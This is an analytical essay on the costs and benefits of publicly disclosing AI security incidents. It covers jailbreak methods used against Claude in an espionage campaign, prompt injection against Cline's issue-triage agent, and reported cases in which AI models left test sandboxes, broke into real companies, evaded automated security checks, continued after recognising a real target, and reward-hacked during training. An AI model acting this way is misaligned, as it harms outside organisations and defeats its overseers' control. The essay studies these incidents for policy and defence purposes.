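A report can also give attackers the idea that something is worth trying. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, a surgeon who later led al-Qaeda, wrote a memo about chemical and biological weapons to Muhammad Atef, the group's military commander. The journalist Alan Cullison found it on a computer he bought in Kabul in 2001. Al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply from easily available materials.

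An al-Qaeda member who had read public warnings about weapons such as nerve gas told a colleague privately that the warnings had given the group the idea. Evidence about the effects of publication is rarely this direct, though he may have exaggerated. Al-Qaeda would probably have thought of such weapons eventually without the warnings, because a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and the attack was reported around the world.

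But the group had not learned how to make anything from the warnings. Al-Zawahiri recommended finding a specialist as the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. Al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, Rauf Ahmad, to look for equipment and cultures. Later Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with scientific training, spent several months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar. The American-led invasion of Afghanistan in late 2001 ended the work. There is no public evidence that the group ever had a usable biological weapon.

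The two effects are easier to keep apart as a multiplication:

chance of a successful attack = chance that someone tries × chance that the attempt succeeds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publicity raises the chance that a group attempts an attack from 1% to 10%, while each attempt still has a 1% chance of success. The chance of a successful attack rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, although the group has learned nothing about how to carry one out. With Grok, almost any attempt could succeed, so the number of images depended mainly on how many people tried.

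The warnings al-Zawahiri described also made the weapons sound easy to produce, but his group did not find them so. An AI company reporting an attempt at biological misuse could make the same mistake by describing only what the user asked for and how alarming the answers were. If the user had no laboratory training and produced nothing, the company could say so. This might discourage imitators, provided the company did not also name the step the user had failed to work out.

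## Did attackers copy the AI-run espionage campaign reported in November 2025?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a 13-page account of hackers who used Claude to do most of the work of breaking into companies and government agencies. It contained no code or prompts, but readers learned that such an attack had worked, much as al-Zawahiri learned from public warnings that biological weapons might be worth trying. Less than a year later, Anthropic was finding criminals and political activists using similar methods. They may have got the idea from the report, but free software that does much the same thing had been available for ten months when the report came out on 13 November.

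### GTG-1002

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

The group had built a framework, a program that hands tasks to an AI model and tracks the results. A human operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical jobs for several instances of Claude Code. The instances scanned the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials and sorted the data they found by its value to an intelligence service. For most of this work they used ordinary open-source security tools, which the group had connected to Claude through the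 Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to operate other software.

Anthropic estimated from the speed and volume of the requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People approved the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen credentials and the choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

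That percentage leaves out building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built it and that this was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. The operators also had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included credentials that didn't work or public information presented as a discovery.

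An attacker could learn mostly general methods from the report. It explained how GTG-1002 divided the work and which results people needed to check. It also described how the group got around Claude's safeguards by giving it jobs that each looked harmless on their own and by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. Anthropic left out the wording of the prompts, the framework's code, the names of the tools and victims, and all indicators of compromise. It revealed little about detection except that sustained activity had eventually exposed the group.

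### The missing indicators

Many security professionals were unimpressed by the report. The researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that it had no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". The Stack collected similar complaints. One consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Another specialist, known as djnn, said it had none of the details such reports normally contain, such as network addresses, file fingerprints and the attackers' tools.

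Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. It had chosen not to release them to the public.

If Beaumont was right, attackers can't have learned much from the report either, so it is hard to blame it for the spread of the method. Attackers already had the techniques, and because the report didn't list indicators, even GTG-1002 could not tell exactly which of its traces Anthropic had found.

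But attackers and defenders don't want exactly the same details. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to see prompts, code samples, failures and where the operators got stuck. Both defenders and anyone trying to build a similar framework could learn from all of these. Indicators would have helped no attacker except GTG-1002 itself, so withholding them did almost nothing to hinder imitators and deprived organisations outside Anthropic's sharing agreements of useful information.

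Beaumont's point about off-the-shelf techniques may also miss what was new. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared GTG-1002 with other accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. GTG-1002 used 30 of the attack techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue, while the median account used 16. Several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk used more than 30, yet GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. Guru and colleagues argue that it stood out because its framework let Claude carry out one technique after another and decide what to do next, which the catalogue has no entry for.

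This is Anthropic's analysis of its own case. The score also reflects who the attacker is and how much damage they do, so a group that broke into government agencies would have scored highly anyway. But if Guru and colleagues are right about what was new, the report described it, and both attackers and defenders could read about it.

Some critics also doubted that a Chinese state group was responsible. As evidence that one was, Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security, and operators who kept office hours and took weekends off. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would use an American model whose maker was likely to notice. She suggested that the hackers may have wanted publicity, which Anthropic's report did provide.

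Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* concedes that such reports are partly marketing but points out that only the companies that run the models can see this kind of misuse. Without the report, outsiders would have had little evidence that anyone had got this far in using AI for espionage.

Anthropic's next large collection of cases, published in September 2026, included indicators for several groups, such as network addresses, domains and malware names. Anthropic does not say whether the criticism prompted this. The collection also named PentAGI, a free framework that several attackers had used or adapted. A beginner who read the 2025 report would still have had to build or find a framework, whereas the 2026 report named one. However, security news sites had already written about PentAGI.

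### How far the method has spread

Anthropic bases its claim that GTG-1002's operating model "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated" on the cases in its September 2026 report. The actors in those cases include spies, criminals and a political activist.

The most striking case may be the activist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029. In the spring of 2026, this French speaker used Claude through stolen access keys to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. GTG-1002 got inside only a handful of about 30, although its targets were probably better defended. At least four of the activist's victims were WordPress websites with a previously undocumented flaw.

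Anthropic doesn't define the operating model precisely, so it's easier to count many different attacks as examples of it. In the attacks by GTG-20006, the suspected Russian espionage group, a person chose each target while Claude ran commands and collected data. In several of the criminal cases, AI agents attacked many victims at once for hours or days with little supervision. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable or novel, so we can't tell from them how common the method is.

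The figures from Guru and colleagues are better for that purpose, though they stop in March 2026. They cover 832 banned accounts over a year that began in March 2025. The share that Anthropic rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, which Guru and colleagues say may partly reflect better detection. The second half began about two months before Anthropic's report, so some of the increase may predate it. Only 54 of the accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, as GTG-1002 had done, so by that measure the full method was still rare.

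*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public ledger, covers a longer period. It lists 289 attacks reported since 2023 in which the attackers are known or credibly suspected to have used AI. For each one, it records whether AI only assisted a person or did some of the attacking with partial or full autonomy. The figures in *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) are:

| Year | Reported incidents | AI did attack work | Share |
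|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The ledger counts published reports, so the sixfold increase doesn't show that AI-run attacks rose by as much. Its compilers warn that the reports cover only what somebody noticed and wrote up. AI companies have become better at detecting misuse, and journalists and security firms have more reason to mention it. One long report can also add several entries at once. The compilers grade 146 of the 289 incidents as confirmed, and only 57 have two or more independent publishers.

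The share is a little more reliable than the count, because it wouldn't change if every kind of incident were reported more often. But it would still rise if investigators became more interested in autonomous attacks, and Anthropic's 2025 report may have had that effect. The report could therefore have increased the number of known cases without inspiring any attacks. The ledger is consistent with a real spread of the method, but we can't tell from it how much of the increase is real or what caused it.

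### PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI

VXControl developed PentAGI for penetration testing, in which a company pays somebody to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* describes an orchestrator agent that receives a goal and coordinates one agent that gathers information, one that plans the attack and one that runs the commands. According to Cyber Security News' *PentAGI*, the framework includes more than 20 professional security tools.

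PentAGI closely resembles GTG-1002's framework. Both divide an attack among several agents, keep a record of what the agents have found and rely on existing tools. By June 2025 PentAGI also ran on a version of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and could stop to consult its user. GTG-1002 used Kali Linux too, according to Guru and colleagues. The group may have borrowed from PentAGI or a similar project, but Anthropic describes the group's framework as custom-built and doesn't say what it was based on.

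CyberStrikeAI is a newer framework with more than 100 tools. It became known when Amazon reported an AI-assisted campaign against FortiGate appliances, which companies use to protect their networks. In *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, Team Cymru reported that it found the framework on a server Amazon had linked to the campaign, and that the server had sent traffic to FortiGate devices. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker, who was probably a Russian speaker, had used CyberStrikeAI to carry out the attacks. That is likely, though the traffic doesn't prove which program on the server sent it.

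The dates of both frameworks matter for the question of copying. Those for PentAGI come from the release notes of VXControl.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January 2025 | First public version of PentAGI |
| 25 June 2025 | PentAGI's first beta version |
| Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic detects GTG-1002 |
| 8 November 2025 | First CyberStrikeAI code appears on GitHub, a site for sharing software |
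| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic publishes its report on GTG-1002 |
| 19 December 2025 | CyberStrikeAI's developer promotes it through a project of the Chinese security company Knownsec |
| 31 December 2025 | PentAGI version 1.0 |
| 20 January to 26 February 2026 | Team Cymru sees 21 servers running CyberStrikeAI |

### Did they read the report?

Attackers could have started working like GTG-1002 because they read about it, downloaded a public framework or thought of the method themselves. Many people may also have had the idea early on, before better models made it practical. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same attacker, who might, for example, have read the report and then looked for a framework.

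If attackers learned the method from the report, some of them should have left traces, such as mentioning the report in a prompt, saving it in their notes or copying a peculiarity of GTG-1002's framework. Anthropic can look for such traces in the prompts of accounts it bans. Its 2026 report mentions none, but Anthropic may not have looked, and an attacker who had read about GTG-1002 would have no particular reason to tell Claude.

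In January 2026, less than two months after Anthropic's report, VXControl added a statement to every PentAGI agent's instructions that the testing was authorised, so that AI companies' filters would not block it. GTG-1002 had deceived Claude with much the same claim, but there is no evidence that VXControl took the idea from the report. A legitimate tester whose work keeps running into refusals would naturally explain that the client has agreed to it, and would be telling the truth.

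CyberStrikeAI's developer cannot have got the idea from the published report, because the first code appeared five days earlier. Some of its users, however, may have become interested after reading about GTG-1002. Team Cymru saw few servers running the framework in November and 21 early the next year. Other users could have heard of it when the developer promoted it in December, and some increase would be normal because new software usually takes time to find users. Some of the 21 servers may also have belonged to legitimate testers.

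There is much better evidence that attackers use public frameworks. Anthropic reports that GTG-50029 and GTG-50020, the criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies, used publicly available frameworks like PentAGI, and that several other operations used such frameworks or modified versions of them. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected Chinese group that used two more, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Investigators identified the software in these cases but don't report how the attackers first heard of it.

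Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google* reports that Google saw a Chinese group, APT31, try out Hexstrike. The Google report it summarises covers the last quarter of 2025, so the trial might have taken place before or after Anthropic published its report on 13 November. If it took place before, Anthropic's report could not have prompted it.

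Public frameworks don't explain every case, since several groups built their own. These groups may have arrived at the idea independently, as similar ideas had appeared earlier in 2025. Researchers at New York University had built a similar framework that automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a public version of ChatGPT, according to CyberScoop. In June 2025, Anthropic identified what it called "vibe hacking", in which an attacker had Claude carry out much of an intrusion but directed it more closely than GTG-1002 did. The idea may not have required much imagination once companies sold agents that could run commands and divide a job among themselves.

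More examples from before 13 November would strengthen the case for independent invention, especially if the attackers' frameworks differed in design. Two reports from October 2025 are sometimes cited, and both show attackers using AI, but neither clearly describes an AI system running an intrusion from start to finish. In one, the security company Volexity concluded that a China-linked group was using language models, partly because the group made nonsensical decisions. In the other, OpenAI described attackers who had used its models to write simple malware.

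Better models would explain why the method spread when it did. PentAGI had been available since January 2025, yet the ledger contains only 13 incidents from that year in which AI did attack work. If a framework were enough, we might expect more. GTG-1002 still had to deal with false claims from Claude, which would have been harder for a beginner who couldn't tell real results from invented ones. As models make fewer of these mistakes, more people can use the same framework without an expert to check its work. Klein's account of misuse at Anthropic also fits. In March 2025 hackers were copying malware out of chatbot conversations, and by September GTG-1002 was letting Claude run commands itself.

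Researchers could test this by running the January 2025 version of PentAGI on a practice network with models released at different times. If it worked much better with a 2026 model, newer models would be the main cause of the progress, while if it hardly improved, later work on the frameworks would seem more important. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and in real attacks the models and frameworks improved together.

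On this evidence, public frameworks and better models probably explain most of the spread. Even without Anthropic's report, criminals in 2026 would have had PentAGI and a model that could run it, so the report's description of the method gave most of them little help.

The publicity may have persuaded more people to try, and this is harder to rule out. The report made headlines around the world, and a criminal who had dismissed AI agents as unreliable might have changed his mind after hearing that a state-sponsored group had used them successfully. A sharp rise in PentAGI downloads on 13 or 14 November 2025 would suggest that people went looking for such software because of the news, although many of them would have been security staff who wanted to understand the threat.

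## Who on the defending side uses the details?

Defenders read incident reports too, and claims about what they gain need the same checks as claims about attackers. A company that tightens its security after reading a report may have been about to do so anyway. The evidence is much better if the company says what it read and when it began to act. In July 2026, one AI company disclosed both.

### From one disclosure to the next

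When Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. OpenAI's staff had discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over its copy of Artifactory, yet nobody seems to have connected the two events.

Investigators used private evidence to connect the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to Artifactory, and OpenAI traced some of the agents' files to an account on another company's storage service. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face's own evidence contained the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.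 OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Hugging Face's public notice included none of those matching details. It may have sped up the conversation, but even without the notice, OpenAI would have had reason to call about the credentials, and Hugging Face would presumably have mentioned the break-in.

Publication made a much clearer difference at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the company began reviewing its own tests on 23 July in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet during a test and broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

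The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models for several AI companies, supplied the environment. Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three victims on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic looked for cases where models had got online from tests that were supposed to be sealed off. It could get that idea from one sentence in OpenAI's announcement, and an attacker would have gained almost nothing from that sentence. The flaws in Artifactory were irrelevant to Anthropic's search, because Claude had reached the internet through a connection that the two companies had left open by mistake.

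The warning then spread privately. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the firm disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs after working on the problem with one customer, evidently Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had told it on 29 July about a website that OpenAI's models had broken into. OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face thus apparently led, through Anthropic and Irregular, to OpenAI learning of another intrusion by its own models.

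| Incident | How the company found out | Made public | Did an earlier disclosure prompt its search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Its own alert on 19 July, then a comparison of evidence with Hugging Face | 21 July | Apparently not; Hugging Face's notice prompted a customer's enquiry |
| Anthropic's models in Irregular's tests | Its own review, begun on 23 July | 30 July | Yes, OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July |
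| OpenAI's models in Irregular's tests | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August | It describes being told, not searching |
| Meta's model in Irregular's tests | Probably from Irregular in late July | 5 August | Unclear |
| Google's model in Irregular's tests | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September | It describes no search of its own |

Meta disclosed the least. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates Meta's statement to 5 August, and Fortune (2026) credits the news site The Information with reporting the incident first. NPR's reporter called the statement "very brief and vague" in Huo (2026), *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage in which Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular but did not say how it found out.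 According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular has since confirmed that it informed all the developers in late July, so Meta probably learned of the incident that way.

Google's models broke into three companies in May. Google made sure the companies knew, but announced nothing until the Wall Street Journal reported the breaches. Google's reason was that the models had done no damage, according to the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google thought its safety checks had worked as intended. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) points out that the public therefore learned of a single fault in stages over seven weeks.

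The delay probably did little harm to other laboratories. Irregular had already informed the four it says were affected, and a laboratory that used a different testing firm could learn what to look for from Anthropic's post of 30 July.

But knowing that an accident has happened doesn't always prevent a similar one. On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) started a test in which it deliberately gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. Some agents went beyond the practice network, and AISI identified 19 such events, two of them by an OpenAI model. AISI's own monitoring triggered an alert on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

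AISI had opened its test on purpose, so checking whether it was sealed would not have helped. A more relevant lesson was to tell the agents exactly what they could do online, since AISI named the lack of such instructions as a possible cause. Anthropic drew a similar lesson on 30 July, after AISI had already stopped its tests. It wrote that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

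Laboratories can also use details about where to search. Only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed were affected, so someone who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one. Irregular added that such incidents usually happened late in a simulation, often after hundreds of steps. It also warned that ordinary monitoring tools are a poor guide because they flag the attacks the models are supposed to carry out. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, so its July review may have missed it, although ETV Bharat does not say when that incident took place.

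Some of the most useful details concern how the developer trained the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes an example from OpenAI's technical report. An agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to read the original, copied it and was rewarded for completing the task. Another laboratory could search its own training records for similar cases, but the information would be of little use to someone planning a break-in.

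### Thirty companies in four days

Anthropic took six days from OpenAI's disclosure to notify its own victims, and nine to publish. That was fast for a company investigating its own accidents, but it would have been too slow against GTG-50020, the criminal who attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. At that rate the attacker reached a new company about every three hours. If the attacks were evenly spaced, the number of companies that a warning came too late for would be:

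companies already attacked = 30 × (days before the warning arrives ÷ 4)

A warning that took a day to arrive would have come too late for 7 or 8 of the 30, and one that took three days would have come too late for 22 or 23. These figures are optimistic, because a company also needs time after the warning to move its keys or switch off the exposed system.

A warning this urgent needs very little detail. One sentence could explain that someone was planting instructions in automated evaluation systems to make them reveal their keys. The attacker's network addresses would also have been useful. According to Anthropic, the attacker used the same infrastructure for this campaign as for an earlier break-in at an AI vendor, so later targets could have blocked those addresses, at least until the attacker changed them.

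Someone would first have had to notice the pattern, and the companies that supply the models were better placed to do that than any single victim. GTG-50020 switched to victims' keys as soon as it obtained them, so its activity appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. A victim might have seen only an unexpected bill, but the suppliers could compare activity across many customers' keys.

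Anthropic published its report, with a list of the attacker's addresses, in September 2026. Other companies can use it to search their logs for earlier visits and prepare for similar attacks, but it could not have protected anyone during those four days. Anthropic writes that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. In its account of the case, it does not say whether any of the thirty companies received a warning in time.

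### What deployers were told to do

An ordinary deployer needs to know which product and versions are affected, where to get the fix, what to look for in its logs and which settings to change. It has less use for a theory of how an agent behaved. In its first notice, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, which they could do without understanding the attack.

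OpenAI's later report showed why replacing tokens was sensible. The agents had found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the site, and posted the credentials on their message board. Hugging Face could report how many users replaced their tokens after 16 July and how many do so in a normal week, but it does not seem to have published either figure.

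Hugging Face also advised other companies to have an AI model they can run on their own machines ready before an incident. When it tried to analyse the intruder's actions with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands, so it used GLM-5.2, which it could run itself. In the comments under the notice, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for a company without Hugging Face's equipment, and another asked for a feed announcing future security incidents. Both were evidently thinking about defence, but the comments don't show whether they acted on it.

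Other organisations passed the lessons on. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) relayed the company's account to readers in Thailand on 21 July, the day OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. The page's counter shows only 155 views, though people may have received the notice in other ways. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) followed on 27 July, written for security chiefs whose companies run AI agents. The alliance says hundreds of them reviewed it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote advice for clients on what Anthropic's disclosure added to OpenAI's.

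This is good evidence that the details reached people responsible for deployers' security, but it doesn't show that any of them installed a patch, searched a log or changed a setting as a result. Security chiefs who review a paper presumably use some of it at work, but they might also agree with it and do nothing about it.

The best-documented response by a customer came from OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask about its data. Irregular, a supplier, has also cut off all internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor. But Irregular was responsible for the faulty environment and had heard about the problem privately, so it would probably have done this even if nothing had been published.

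Wiz's figures on vulnerable Artifactory servers show that many organisations had still not installed every fix in September. They don't measure how many had installed the earlier fixes because of the news. JFrog could find out by comparing downloads of the fixed versions before and after the product's name became public in late July.

Deployers also can't search their logs for an intruder without details that identify it. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. Anthropic contacted that company, but its post didn't give the owners of the other targets any network addresses or exact times to look for. Most of them probably needed to do nothing, since strangers scan internet servers constantly. An owner who wanted to make sure would have had to ask Anthropic.

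In another of the incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic privately gave PyPI's staff the relevant indicators. The staff could use them to look for related accounts and packages, and nobody outside PyPI had the records to do this equally well.

### What regulators receive in confidence

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's SB 53 requires developers of leading models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, and exempts these reports from public-records requests. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents the same way.

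If these reports contained everything, regulators would have no need of public ones. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the state laws covered the Hugging Face breach at all. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury or a billion dollars' worth of damage. The fourth has three conditions, all of which an incident must meet:

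1. The model deceived its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. This happened outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.
3. It demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena think the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company. The third seems hardest to satisfy, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The first was unclear when they wrote in July, because nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

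Later publications helped with that question. An independent review by METR and Redwood Research, which The Next Web summarised in August, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies and had put less effort into evading people. This doesn't settle whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the legal sense, but a regulator could hardly have assessed that condition without such evidence. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the law doesn't require a developer to report until it has established such facts, even though the purpose of a report is to bring them out.

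Europe's rules have a different gap. The duties under Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, but OpenAI never released the internal research model that carried out most of the breach. The Next Web concludes that the rules may not cover that model, though this is a journalist's reading that no court seems to have tested. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also took part, and one agent that used it ran code on a Hugging Face server. The AI Office might therefore be entitled to a report about that model's share of the attack, but such a report would leave out most of what happened.

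Even when a state law applies, it requires little more than the date and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. They list what a regulator would want to know about the breach: how hard the test environment was to escape, whether there had been earlier warnings, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and tell those affected, and how it planned to restart its tests safely. OpenAI's public technical report in August addressed most of this. So on several points it gave regulators more than the state laws would have required OpenAI to tell them in confidence.

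Authorities that have no right to a confidential report can also learn of an incident through publication. Alabama is not one of the three states whose laws Arnold and Llerena discuss, but its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI some weeks after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. An attorney general can use a subpoena to demand unpublished details, so to issue one, Alabama's may have needed to know only that the breach had happened and whose agents were responsible.

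A register compiled from public reports, on the other hand, will miss whatever those reports miss. *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), a 10 August entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, covers the cases in Irregular's tests and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It leaves out Google, which had known about its own case for more than a week, so anyone who relied on the entry would have counted three affected developers instead of four.

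Arnold and Llerena accept that some details are dangerous or commercially sensitive, and that companies need assurances of confidentiality. They still want public discussion where possible, because most of the people who analysed the Hugging Face breach well in its first days worked outside government. They write that many of the best questions came from academics, online sceptics, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors. None of these people would have seen a confidential report unless a regulator had hired them.

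Confidential information can also reach an office that can't use it. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what officials can share from companies' assessments of their internal models, even though the federal government would probably handle any threat to national security. The European Commission and EU countries, by contrast, can share information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. This might be how an American official eventually learned about a risk from an American company's model.

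### What the public needs to know

Much of the political response required no technical detail. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta that called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. It cited a Reuters story about Meta's statement. The letter needed only the facts that a Meta model had got out of a test and hacked another company, and that similar incidents had happened elsewhere. Senator Bernie Sanders needed no more detail than this to demand that OpenAI and Anthropic pause development, a demand the Irish Times attributes to the companies' disclosures.

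Meta's vague statement was therefore enough to start an argument about regulation, but much less useful for deciding what the regulation should require. OpenAI's agents had escaped by exploiting flaws that nobody knew about, while Irregular had left a connection open. A rule that made companies check their test environments for internet access might have prevented an accident like Irregular's, but would have done little about one like OpenAI's.

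People can easily confuse the two incidents. The Irish Times article about Google said Irregular was also at the centre of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had already stated on 4 August that the incident in Irregular's tests was separate, and according to its technical report, the escape that led to the Hugging Face breach happened in OpenAI's own environment. Readers of the article might have blamed a contractor for a failure inside OpenAI.

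Critics need dates to judge a company's conduct. The Next Web used OpenAI's report to show that an internal team had seen models reach the open internet in late May, well before the break-in at Hugging Face, and that an alert in June had not stopped the tests. Without the timeline, the public would have known that the agents escaped but not that OpenAI had missed chances to prevent it. Publishing the timeline still carries some risk, because attackers can also learn from missed alarms, as the June episode showed.

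Other facts are of almost no use to attackers. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports complaints that Irregular's account added nothing to the earlier disclosures and did not give the total number of incidents. That number would help the public judge whether this was one unlucky test or a persistent problem, but it is hard to see how an attacker would use it.

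The public may also want to know whether a model stops when it realises that its target is real. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because its systems gave the year as 2026. A newer research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, and the same caution applies to comparing its models with Google's.

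Outsiders have to take most of this on trust unless they can read what the agents did. Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI incident and was discussing an independent review with METR. It was still planning that review when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish agents' traces, which would show what engineers asked for and what the agents did.

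Complete traces would also help attackers a lot, since they can contain working exploits and stolen credentials. But the passage in which Opus 4.7 recognises a real company and continues is separate from the commands it used to get in. The publisher could release the model's reasoning and remove most of the commands, although outsiders would then have to trust that it had not also removed anything embarrassing.

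## When does public release do better than private notification?

Because Anthropic had privately warned PyPI's staff about Claude's malicious package, protecting PyPI doesn't count as a benefit of publication. Nor is it a cost of publication when an attacker reads about a method they had already learned on a forum. A comparison of public release with private notification has to leave such people out:

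net benefit of publishing = (attacks prevented at defenders whom private notification would have missed) − (extra attacks by people who would not otherwise have learned the details)

Private notification can fail because the publisher doesn't know that a defender exists, gets no answer from it, or writes to it too late.

Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, who are the hardest to affect, because many weaker ones may learn something from publication. Similarly, defenders are sometimes large technology companies that would probably have discovered the same thing themselves, in which case publication helps them little. The comparison also leaves out benefits unrelated to preventing attacks, such as letting outsiders hold developers to account. Publishing could therefore be right even when it helps attackers slightly more than defenders.

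### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with more than five million installs. In December 2025 its maintainers set up an AI agent, running on Claude, to sort the bug reports posted on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the agent could run commands, so a stranger could plant instructions in a report and have the agent carry them out. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could use this to get the credentials Cline used to release new versions.

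Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) describes his attempts to report a flaw to Cline privately. He used GitHub's private reporting system and email on 1 January 2026, then emailed a developer on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and emailed the company again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number. On 9 February he published the details, and Cline removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes.

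On 17 February somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The package contained no malicious code, but for about eight hours everyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent they had not asked for. The security company StepSecurity put downloads at roughly 4,000, according to The Hacker News (2026).

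The attack on Cline began before Khan's article was published. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) could give the impression that the attacker learned of the flaw from the article, because it opens by saying that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw" eight days after Khan's disclosure. The package did appear then, as Snyk reports, but the attack was already under way.

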